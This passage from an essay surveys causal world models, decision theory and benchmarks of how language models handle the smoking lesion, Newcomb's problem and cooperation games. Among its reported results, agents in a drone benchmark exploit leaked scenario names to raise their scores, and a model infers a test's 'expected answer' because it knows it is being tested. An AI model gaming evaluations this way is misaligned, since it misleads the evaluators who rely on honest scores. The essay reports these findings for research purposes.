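An agent can even create a hidden confounder in its own experience. Many agents plan with a world model, which predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions. Predicting every future image takes a lot of compute, so engineers often use a partial model that leaves some observations out. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead the agent.

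In one example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. Its model predicts the reward from the actions alone, without information about which bear it met.

In the agent's experience, going to the forest and hugging nearly always earned 1, so that is what the model predicts for the plan "visit, then hug". The planner compares this with 0.6 and goes to the forest. But a plan to hug whatever it meets would earn only

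0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

Even the best policy, which looks at the bear first, averages 0.5, so the agent should stay at home. The bear is a hidden confounder for the model, although the agent saw the bear when acting.

Rezende and colleagues correct this by giving the model something that lies between what the agent observes and what it does. The simplest choice is the intended action, as in the casino:

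1. The agent looks at the bear and forms an intention.
2. It usually carries out the intention, but sometimes takes a random action instead. The log records both the intention and the action.
3. The model learns how likely each intention is, and what reward follows from each combination of intention and action.
4. When planning, the agent treats its future intention as a chance event that it will observe before it acts.

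The model now predicts that after going to the forest, the agent will intend to hug half the time and to run half the time. Hugging earns 1 when the agent intends to hug and −0.5 when it intends to run. The best plan is to follow the intention, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent stays at home. Without the random actions, the agent would never hug a grizzly, and the model couldn't learn what happens if it does.

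This works even if the agent's habits are bad. An agent that hugged grizzlies and ran from teddies could plan to do the opposite of what it intended, like the gambler. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and calculated what each kind of model would learn from them. Planning with the corrected model never gave a lower value than the original policy, and the agent could always achieve that value in reality. The uncorrected model overestimated the achievable value by more as the original policy improved.

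Experiments with trained networks gave similar results. In a small version of Pac-Man, planning with the corrected model earned visibly more reward. In a 3D maze, food was placed at random on the left or right, so a model should predict food at the end of a path about half the time. The corrected model did, while the uncorrected model predicted food too often. For the maze, the researchers recorded the policy's action probabilities instead of a single intended action.

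The correction relies on access to the agent's internal workings, so it can't fix records of people whose intentions nobody logged. It also protects only against changes in the agent's policy, not against changes in the environment.

An evidential decision theorist would not make the planner's error, even though the error looks evidential because the planner ranks plans by conditional expectations. As long as the agent keeps its habits, hearing that it went to the forest and hugged something would be good news, since it must have met a teddy. But an evidential decision theorist deciding whether to leave home would compare going with staying, and she would stay because E[U | go] is only 0.5. If she considered committing herself to hug whatever she met, she would realise that her old habits no longer applied, and that the hug would not be evidence of what kind of bear she had met.

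## Imitating agents that run experiments

The agent in the forest could correct its world model only because it sometimes took random actions while learning. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a behavioural clone can learn to experiment from records alone, if those records show an expert experimenting and the clone is allowed to run its own experiments once it is in use. Their result is the strongest evidence that training on stored records need not produce a policy that follows correlations.

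### Copying an expert who experiments

Each episode has a new causal graph over five numerical variables, A to E. The program draws the arrows, their strengths and the amount of noise at random. The expert explores for five turns, starting with a random variable and working through all five in order, setting each to 4 or −4 and observing the others. The program then selects a variable to maximise, and the expert makes the intervention that raises it most. The clone is a transformer with memory of the whole episode, trained only to predict the expert's next action.

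Suppose A influences both D and E, and nothing else influences E. D and E then rise and fall together, so a policy that followed correlations might try to raise E by raising D. The experiments show that setting A changes E but setting D does not. The clone can't just memorise that it should set A, because the next episode has a different graph. It has to learn to set whichever variable changed the target in the experiments.

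Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the clone had learned this general rule by training it on 1,277 structures in which D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test graphs, D was either the best variable to set for raising E or a step on the path from the best variable to E. The network has separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not make it treat D and E like the pairs it had seen in training.

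The clone earned close to the best possible reward on the test graphs. Since a cruder rule might also have done well, Lampinen and colleagues compared the clone's choices with those of four such rules. Two made simple use of the experiments, for example by repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the target. The other two used only correlations, with or without controlling for the other variables. The clone's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched those of any of the four rules.

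The clone needed to intervene at test time to do well. In one variant, it only watched the variables vary naturally during its exploratory turns, in both training and testing. It did much worse, even on graphs like those in its training, but still better than with no exploratory turns.

The clone also needed varied training data, coping less well with the new link when trained on 428 causal structures and badly when trained on 195. This may help explain why the behavioural clones in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) learned the causal structures in their training data but couldn't handle new ones. According to *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026), ordinary next-word training doesn't teach a transformer to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text, and larger models and datasets don't fix this. A clone could therefore learn a good experimental strategy and still respond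 to some irrelevant cues.

### Why these records don't mislead the clone

In the five-armed bandit, training on recordings of an expert caused self-delusion because the expert knew from the start which arm was best. Here the expert starts out ignorant and discovers the graph through experiments the clone can also see. It chooses experiments by a fixed, partly random routine, so the choices carry no information about the graph, and conditioning on them gives the same answer as intervening. The expert's final choice does depend on the graph, but only through results in the clone's memory. No hidden confounder remains, so the clone doesn't need the live expert that counterfactual teaching requires.

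Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data need not be purely observational. A written record of an experiment still contains the results of an intervention, and the text that language models learn from includes many such records, in scientific articles and in accounts of people debugging programs. The usual limits still apply when the records contain no experiments or when the expert has private knowledge. For example, if the expert had known each graph in advance and skipped the exploratory turns, the clone would have had no way to work out what to do in a new graph.

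The clone acts like a causal decision theorist. It also changes its action when the engineer changes the goal, unlike the clone that braked for a dashboard light. But an evidential decision theorist could do just as well with these experiments, as it could with the online learner's coin tosses. The result shows that passive training can produce a policy that distinguishes correlation from control, but not that such training favours one decision theory over the other.

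### Learning from explanations

In a second, more visual environment, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features. It finds out which feature counts by changing objects with a magic wand and seeing which choices earn a reward. The clone learned much better when it was also trained to predict short explanations, such as that an object was correct because it was uniquely square.

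Explanations can also determine which feature a clone learns to use when the rest of the data don't. In one version without experiments, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so no number of examples could show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the clones on objects that were each unique in only one way. Clones that had learned to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape or texture, chose the object that was unique in that feature. Presumably they would have followed false explanations just as readily.

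The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word, on a text version of the experimental task. The prompt contained four example games in which the feature that determined the reward was always one of two, such as colour or shape. In the test game, it was the third feature. Chinchilla could find and use this new feature only with help, such as explanations or step-by-step reasoning in the examples.

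The researchers favoured Chinchilla by trying ten prompts for each case and keeping the one that worked best on the two familiar features. Its performance also depended heavily on what the expert in the examples did. When the expert worked in the order colour, shape, texture and stopped as soon as it found the answer, none of the examples showed it trying texture, and Chinchilla did far worse on games where texture was the new feature.

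### One choice and no experiments

Susan gets no exploratory turns. She decides once whether to smoke, and she learns about the cancer too late to use the information. A clone of an expert experimenter would therefore do no better in her place than the clone that could only observe.

An engineer whose policy decides for many people could have it first assign some of them to smoke or abstain by coin toss, to find out whether smoking causes cancer at the rates in the survey or a lesion explains the difference. If the lesion is responsible, a trial with 14 people in each group would typically turn even odds into odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the lesion. A policy could learn this procedure by imitating researchers who had used it on other suspected causes, but not from the smoking survey, in which nobody experiments.

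If an agent cannot run experiments, someone has to give it the missing information, either the results of a trial or a reliable explanation of where the correlation comes from. Researchers provide such an explanation when they describe the smoking lesion problem to a language model.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes in conditions must have learned a causal model of everything that influences its utility. "Learned" here means that one could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, whether or not the agent stores it in a recognisable form.

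Suppose an adviser sees whether a person smokes and decides whether to buy them insurance that costs 50 and pays 100 if they get cancer. In the survey's population, 60.5 per cent of smokers and 17.7 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, so the adviser should insure only the smokers. Then somebody orders the whole population to smoke. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in this example, so the cancer rate stays at 34 per cent and the adviser should insure nobody. If smoking did cause cancer at the survey's rates, the adviser should insure everybody. An adviser who reliably gets this right must know whether smoking causes cancer.

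The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. Keep everyone smoking on orders, so that smoking is no longer a clue. Give the lesion to a fraction p of people, chosen at random, and remove it from the rest. The best decision switches when

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5

which happens at p = 1/2. Next, give cancer itself to a fraction q and remove the lesion from everyone. The decision now switches when

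q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5

which happens at q = 4/9. Someone who knew only these two switching points could solve for the 0.1 and the 0.9, the cancer rates without and with the lesion. If the agent is merely close to optimal, the same approach recovers an approximate model, with small losses in utility leading to proportionally small errors. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough for choosing nearly optimally.

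The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every change that sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and with random mixtures of such changes. The theorem also doesn't apply to certain finely tuned environments. The original version requires that the agent's decision not affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions have such effects.

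Another assumption is that the best decision depends on the environment. The smoking lesion problem violates it, because smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining no matter how common the lesion or cancer becomes. A policy that always smokes is therefore optimal under all such changes, even if it has learned nothing about the lesion or cancer. The return-conditioned policy that smoked when given a target return of +10 was such a policy. Choosing correctly in Susan's problem is therefore no evidence that a policy has learned the lesion's role.

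The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could acquire its causal model. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strong the incentive. The smoking survey fits both causal explanations, so an adviser trained on it alone would have to guess what would happen if everyone smoked because they were ordered to. Lampinen and colleagues' clone avoids this problem by collecting new data in every episode. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in the same environment.

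### Do language-model agents experiment?

Researchers have recently tested language-model agents by letting them intervene in systems the agents didn't know. All the models below now have successors, but the tests give some idea of what ordinary training had produced by the first half of 2026.

The simplest system is a machine that switches on when the right objects are on it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used four objects, two of which mattered. Under the first rule, either of the two was enough to switch the machine on, and under the second, it needed both. GPT-5 identified the objects and the rule in all 24 trials under the first rule and 22 of 24 under the second. Among adults who ran their own tests, 48 of 51 succeeded under the first rule and 34 of 51 under the second. A weaker model, deepseek-chat, succeeded in 11 and 1 of 24 trials, respectively.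 When the machine needs both objects, testing them one at a time reveals very little, so an agent that had only learned Lampinen and colleagues' fixed routine would struggle.

In more complicated systems, the benefits of intervening were mixed. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked agents to draw the causal graph behind a small dataset with four to seven variables. The score, out of 100, combines how many of an agent's arrows were right with how many of the real arrows it found:

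| Method | Observing only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard statistical method | 13.6 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Random guessing scored 23.6. PC improved greatly once it had a simple rule for choosing interventions, so the experiments were informative. But the language models gained little or nothing from them, and giving the models statistical tools made them intervene less. Deb and colleagues treat these results as a check on the benchmark, partly because random guessing does well.

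In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from intervening. Their agents studied crystals and then predicted the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeyed the same laws. With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92 per cent of the time from observations alone, but scored only 47 on a similar measure of whether it had the causal graph right. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent and its graph score rose to 80. Correlations can be enough to predict the frequency of a crystal that nobody is going to alter, so the high accuracy without interventions isn't a causal mistake.

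Many agents stopped experimenting too early. In the tests with four and five variables, they left about half of their interventions unused, and the agents that failed tended to finish with a theory that contradicted their own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy on the four-variable problems from 48 to 60 per cent.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match to a smoking lesion with experiments allowed. An agent designs drones, tests up to 200 of them and submits a final design. Low-flying drones are lost more often because they happen to be in zones with strong electromagnetic interference, which the agent can't see at first. The correlation suggests a better engine, but altitude doesn't cause the losses, and the remedy is shielding and a signal filter. The best design saves about 80 per cent of drones. Only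 two runs in this group of scenarios came close to the best possible result, and the language models that graded the agents' reports gave neither run any credit for causal reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate of the 30 models across all 14 scenarios, at 68.0 per cent. This somewhat understates how well it experimented, because it scored about 30 per cent in the two scenarios where conditions changed between the tests and the final mission. It averaged 74.4 per cent in the other twelve, but 69.9 per cent in the six of those with hidden interference. A low score does not prove that an agent trusted the correlation with altitude, since the agent could have chosen the wrong equipment for another reason.

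The software accidentally exposed the scenarios' internal names, some of which included the words "deployment zone trap", and agents from 13 models repeated them in their reports. On those runs, having the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points compared with runs after Chen and colleagues hid it. The agents could evidently use a hint about the trap, even though they seldom worked out the mechanism from their own experiments.

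## How language models answer the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem

Susan's story explains why smoking and cancer are correlated, so a language model doesn't have to infer the reason. The model was probably also trained on many discussions of what she should do. Its answer therefore tests whether it still treats a correlation as a reason to act after being told that the correlation isn't causal.

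### Seven models that take one box

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test, from early 2026, of seven leading models, all of which now have successors. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box when asked for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem. When asked about the smoking lesion later in the same conversations, five said with high confidence that they would smoke, Kimi said so with low confidence, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

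An earlier survey, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, tested nine models on Newcomb's problem in June 2025. All nine chose one box, although Mistral's model did so only after the user insisted that it choose.

Philosophers are much more divided than the models. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31 per cent of philosophers favoured one box and 39 per cent favoured two. Among decision theorists, the figures were 21 and 73 per cent, so the models aren't just repeating the experts' majority view.

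### Which theories fit both answers

Neither of the two main theories, in its simplest form, gives the models' pair of answers:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Naive EDT | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | Smoke |

Naive EDT (EDT without the tickle defence) treats the correlations in both problems as reasons to act, while CDT treats neither correlation as a reason. FDT treats only the correlation between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem as a reason, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure.

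EDT can also recommend both smoking and one-boxing, if the tickle defence works for the lesion but fails for the predictor. Ellery Eells thought it worked for both, but it is reasonable to think it works only for the lesion if a good predictor knows more about an agent than the agent can learn by reflecting.

EDT gives a language model a further reason to smoke if the model answers as itself. It has no lungs or genes, so people who smoke are the wrong reference class for it, and its choice is no evidence that it has the lesion.

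The models might also be following no theory. Nearly everyone who writes about the smoking lesion says that Susan should smoke, and many people who discuss Newcomb's problem online favour taking one box. A model that had learned the popular answer to each problem separately would give the same two answers. Two answers aren't enough to rule this out, particularly when the prompt only names the problems and the model has to recall the details.

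### When the prize is $1,001

The early-2026 test also included a question about whether the models would change their answer if the opaque box could hold $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Gemini gave the same answer, but with much less confidence.

The idea of changing the prize came from a comment by Brian Tomasik about surveys of people. With the usual sums, someone unsure which theory is right has a good reason to take one box, because this gains nearly $1 million if one-boxers are right and loses only $1,000 if they are wrong. If the prize in the opaque box is $1,001 and the predictor is perfect, one-boxing gains only $1 if one-boxers are right and still loses $1,000 if they are wrong. A model that took one box because it was hedging between theories should therefore switch to taking both.

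*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* suggests that a model that switches wasn't reasoning from principle. This is too quick, because EDT itself can recommend switching. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time and calculated:

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × 1,001 ≈ $991

E[U | both boxes] = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 ≈ $1,010

With these numbers, an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes, and so does an FDT agent, who would use the same probabilities. Taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 2001/2002, or about 99.95 per cent, compared with 50.05 per cent in the original problem.

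Grok did the same calculation, got the same results and still took one box, which is hard to justify under any of the three theories. Claude also stuck with one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct if the predictor is perfect. Claude said it had been mistaken to find one-boxing appealing partly because of the size of the original prize, but the size ought to matter whenever the predictor is fallible. The prompt didn't say how accurate the predictor was, so the models that switched and most of those that didn't could have been following the same theory.

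### A larger set of questions

A set of several hundred questions gives firmer evidence than two famous puzzles. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published one in 2024, which now goes by the name DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes its two parts:

- **Capability.** 407 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers. For example, a model may have to say what CDT recommends in a given situation. Random guessing gets 40 per cent right.
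- **Attitude.** 130 questions have no agreed answer and show which theory a model favours, for instance by asking whether it would take one box.

One item in the dataset describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and late waking. It has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with late waking in place of smoking. Getting up early doesn't remove the gene, so under CDT anyone who enjoys sleeping late should do so, whereas under naive EDT they should get up early.

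In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that scored higher on capability questions were more likely to take one box. Models that did better on general knowledge tests and in users' ratings were also more likely to do so. The capability questions have since become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly.

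The capability score still correlates with a preference against CDT. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's models, and about 0.8 among all models together.

The correlation with capability alone can't show that models reject CDT once they understand it, though they may. Newer models score higher on capability, but they were also trained differently, which could have changed their attitudes directly. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the preference just as well as capability does. Training text, copying between companies and practice with other agents could all explain the preference, but nobody has established which of them matters.

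A better comparison keeps the model the same and varies how long it reasons, since extra reasoning can't change what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports this test on several recent models. With more reasoning, they answered more capability questions correctly and also agreed with EDT more often. This supports the idea that more reasoning moves these models away from CDT. However, DTBench's makers looked for the same effect in the most recent models and found the results too noisy to be very informative, partly because those models already do well with little reasoning.

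### Evidential scores without the evidential mistake

DTBench includes very few problems like the smoking lesion, so high agreement with EDT on it doesn't show that a model would abstain from smoking. In a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, the dataset's makers explain that they didn't want to score abstaining as the evidential answer, because defenders of EDT usually deny that it recommends abstaining in realistic versions of the problem. Most of the attitude questions are closer to Newcomb's problem, where EDT and FDT agree, so the score measures opposition to CDT more than support for EDT.

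A few questions do separate EDT from FDT. In one called XOR blackmail, an agent may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Paying doesn't prevent the scandal.

If the letter has arrived and the agent pays, there must be no scandal, so it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, so it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying cannot change whether the scandal has happened.

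FDT also recommends refusing, because it compares policies. Say that the chance of a scandal is 10 per cent. An agent who would pay loses $150 million when there is a scandal and $100 million when there isn't, for an average loss of

0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 100 = $105 million

An agent who would refuse loses only 0.1 × $150 million = $15 million on average. It gets a letter only when there is a scandal.

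This question can distinguish FDT from the kind of EDT that smokes and takes one box. An agent who treats a prediction as evidence in Newcomb's problem should also do so here, and pay. Claude Mythos 5 refused to pay. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed their shared recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. FDT therefore fits 100 of the 102 answers, while EDT fits at most 92.

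The comparison is somewhat biased towards FDT. It relies on Mythos 5's own account of what FDT recommends, which no expert checked, and the model might have attributed to FDT an answer it had already picked. Anthropic also used only the answers that discussed FDT or related theories, and such answers are more likely to favour them.

The pattern was less clear in Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* argues that the model's apparent sympathy for EDT is really a trend towards something closer to FDT. But Emery Cooper, who helped to make DTBench, went through 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. Cooper thinks that EDT and FDT recommend the same thing in 13 of them, so most of the model's departures from EDT were departures from FDT too. Only two of the questions separated ordinary EDT from FDT in the way that XOR blackmail does.

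Cooper left out another 16 responses to questions that test other things as well. In one of these questions, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no four times out of four. The scoring counts this as a causal answer, but someone who favoured EDT could also think no warning was necessary.

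Like FDT, an updateless version of EDT recommends refusing the blackmailer, because it selects the policy that would have looked best before any letter arrived. One of the dataset's makers says in the same discussion that they know of no case where updateless EDT and FDT very clearly differ. The team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately, by adding questions on which the ordinary and updateless versions of EDT give different answers.

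### Problems generated by a program

A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* (roughly, "The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), relies less on familiar stories. It used a program to generate 64 problems by varying the problem type, subject and payoffs. Fifteen models gave 5,760 responses, an average of six per model for each problem, and 84 per cent of the responses supported EDT.

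This makes it less likely that the preference comes only from memorised answers to Newcomb's problem. But the models correctly answered 93.8 per cent of questions about EDT and only 48.7 per cent of those about CDT, so it isn't clear that they considered CDT and rejected it. A habit of giving the evidential answer, whatever the question, could produce both results, because it would score well on the EDT questions and lose marks on the CDT ones whenever the theories disagreed.

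DTBench tested a related explanation, that all models have the same bias towards EDT and stronger models are just better at working out what it recommends. It compared each model's attitude to a situation with its understanding of that situation. Overall capability still predicted attitude after controlling for understanding, so this explanation doesn't seem sufficient to account for the data.

### Familiar problems and borrowed opinions

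Language models were trained on many discussions of these problems, and their vocabulary reflects this. Commenters on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that some of the models called the predictor "Omega", a name used on the forum LessWrong but seldom by academic philosophers. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, 63 per cent favoured one box and 7 per cent favoured two. A model trained mainly on LessWrong would probably take one box, while one trained mainly on academic papers might not. The author who surveyed the models found it odd that none of the nine mentioned functional decision theory (FDT) if LessWrong had shaped their answers, though two mentioned similar theories when a commenter repeated the question.

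When asked directly which decision theory is correct, two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100. Fable often added that it preferred theories from the LessWrong tradition more generally. The matching answers show that each model's stated opinion is stable for that prompt, but they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence that FDT guides the model's choices.

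Other prompts produce less consistent results. On one version of Newcomb's problem, Fable 5 took both boxes, contrary to FDT. When the prompt also told it to ignore what most philosophers think and consider its own position, it took only one. Fable 5 may have been reporting expert opinion in its first answer, which would make that answer weak evidence of what it would do if it actually faced the choice. Even so, a researcher who had used only one of these prompts would have misjudged how firm the model's view was.

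A model that recognises a problem can also infer which answer the questioner wants. When given XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 identified the 2017 paper on functional decision theory that contains the problem, recalled that the paper recommends refusing, and concluded that the "expected answer" was no. Its earlier reasoning was sound, so it might have refused anyway. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may partly explain such answers.

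### The smoking lesion in disguise

Borrowed answers would be less useful on a problem with the same structure but an unfamiliar story. *Smoking Lesion* calls the usual statement of the problem needlessly confusing and already recommends replacing the cigarettes with a version about toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection.

DTBench contains at least one disguised smoking lesion, which Cooper describes as analogous to a version in which both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence would smoke. Opus 4.7 got it wrong, choosing the answer that corresponds to abstaining. DTBench scores that answer as causal, even though CDT smokes in the standard smoking lesion. The usual positions are apparently reversed here, but Cooper's brief description doesn't explain how.

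This is the closest thing to evidence that a leading model makes the smoking-lesion mistake when the problem doesn't mention smoking. It is only one question and one model, and Opus 4.7 may have misread the question, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the unanimous answers to the famous version. Several disguised problems with different stories would be more informative, especially if some had a real causal link, so that a model couldn't succeed by always ignoring correlations.

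The drone-design task gave agents a problem similar to the smoking lesion, with interference in place of the lesion. But the agents had to discover the causal structure, so a failure could come from poor experiments or a poor decision rule. To isolate the decision rule, a test should state the causal facts plainly and vary only the story.

### Choosing whether to cooperate

Games come closer to testing behaviour, because the model has to make a move instead of giving an opinion about a theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. But if the players reason alike, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

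Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten responses for each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as CDT does.

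Many of the models interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They still had to assume something about what the other player would do otherwise. Most often they assumed it would defect. With the payoffs above and a similarity of b, this gives

E[U | cooperate] = b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

E[U | defect] = 0

so cooperation is better when b is above 50 per cent. A few responses instead assumed that the other player would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth 2 × (1 − b), and cooperation is better only above 75 per cent. Two models could therefore follow the same decision theory and switch at different points.

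Kundu and colleagues also changed the payoffs, and the models' choices shifted roughly as a formal version of this reasoning predicts. This shift is more convincing than a single choice would be, and it makes kindness a less likely explanation. Another language model analysed the written reasoning and found that concern for the player's own payoff was common throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of responses.

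Some of the behaviour fits none of the theories. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in seven responses out of ten, and went back to defecting every time at higher scores, although greater similarity should only make cooperation more attractive. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were only random noise. An agent following either EDT or FDT would ignore such a score if it understood where the score came from.

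These games test how models answer Newcomb-like problems, where EDT and FDT agree, so they can't show whether a model would abstain from smoking. They do show that a model that takes one box may not choose similarly in other problems. The June 2025 survey had already found hints of this in a pilot, where models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems are very similar. Training a model to play against its own copies can also make it more sympathetic to CDT.

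### Comparing the stated theory with the choices

Researchers can study a language model's choices without relying on its explanations. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose repeatedly between two options that differed in several graded attributes. They fitted a statistical model to those choices, then compared the attribute that best explained each choice with the one given as most important in the language model's explanation. The statistical model predicted new choices well, so the choices followed a consistent pattern.

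Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then calculate which utilities would make that choice the best one. They can then check whether the model can describe those utilities in words. The probabilities are useful for studying decision theory because, without them, an agent with an unusual decision theory can look just like one with mistaken beliefs.

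A similar method would work for the gene that causes heart attacks and late waking. An experimenter could reuse the numbers from the smoking survey, count a heart attack as a loss of 100 points, and tell the model that waking late has no effect on the heart. The experimenter would then ask the model how likely a heart attack is if it gets up early and if it sleeps late, and have it choose between the two as the value of a lie-in rises from 1 point to 60. A model that follows CDT or FDT should sleep late at every value. One that treats the survey's correlation as evidence about itself should get up early until a lie-in is worth 42.8 points, even if it describes itself as following FDT.

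## Reinforcement learning against predictors and copies

Developers train language models partly on the models' own choices. A model tries an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to answer that way again. On the smoking data, this kind of learning led to smoking, because the learner's choices were unrelated to who had the lesion. But what predictors and copies do depends on how the learner chooses, so the correlation between act and outcome remains when the learner makes its own decisions.

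### Repeating what has worked

The law of effect says to repeat whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent who does this in Newcomb-like problems ends up following EDT. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, and the argument is short:

1. The agent faces the same kind of problem many times, keeps trying every act, and records the average reward that followed each one.
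2. By the law of large numbers, the average for act a approaches E[R | a], the reward expected given that the agent did a.
3. The agent picks the act with the highest average, so it picks the act with the highest E[R | a]. If reward is all it cares about, this is what EDT recommends.

Suppose the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque one holds 10 or nothing. In every round, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice with 90 per cent accuracy. The agent earns 9 on average when it takes only the opaque box, and 5 + 1 = 6 when it takes both. It therefore learns to take only the opaque box, although taking both would have earned it 5 more in every round. With these amounts, the agent learns this whenever the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

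Oesterheld notes that this description of EDT often surprises people. It is less surprising given that the online learner came to smoke by the same rule. So the law of effect can produce both smoking and one-boxing, the pair of answers that most of the language models gave.

The proof assumes that E[R | a] stays constant while the agent learns. This is true if the predictor forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, but not if the rewards depend on the agent's policy, which changes as it learns.

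### A predictor that knows only the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies rewards that depend directly on the learner's policy. In one example, a driverless car chooses between careful and aggressive driving. If it picked a style at random each day, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and the careful days might well turn out better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, people start cutting them off, so careful driving works less well than the random trial suggested.

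Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, but can't foresee the random draw that settles each choice. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for AI, since a program can choose more or less at random while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The average rewards are

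one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 5 + 10p

and the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

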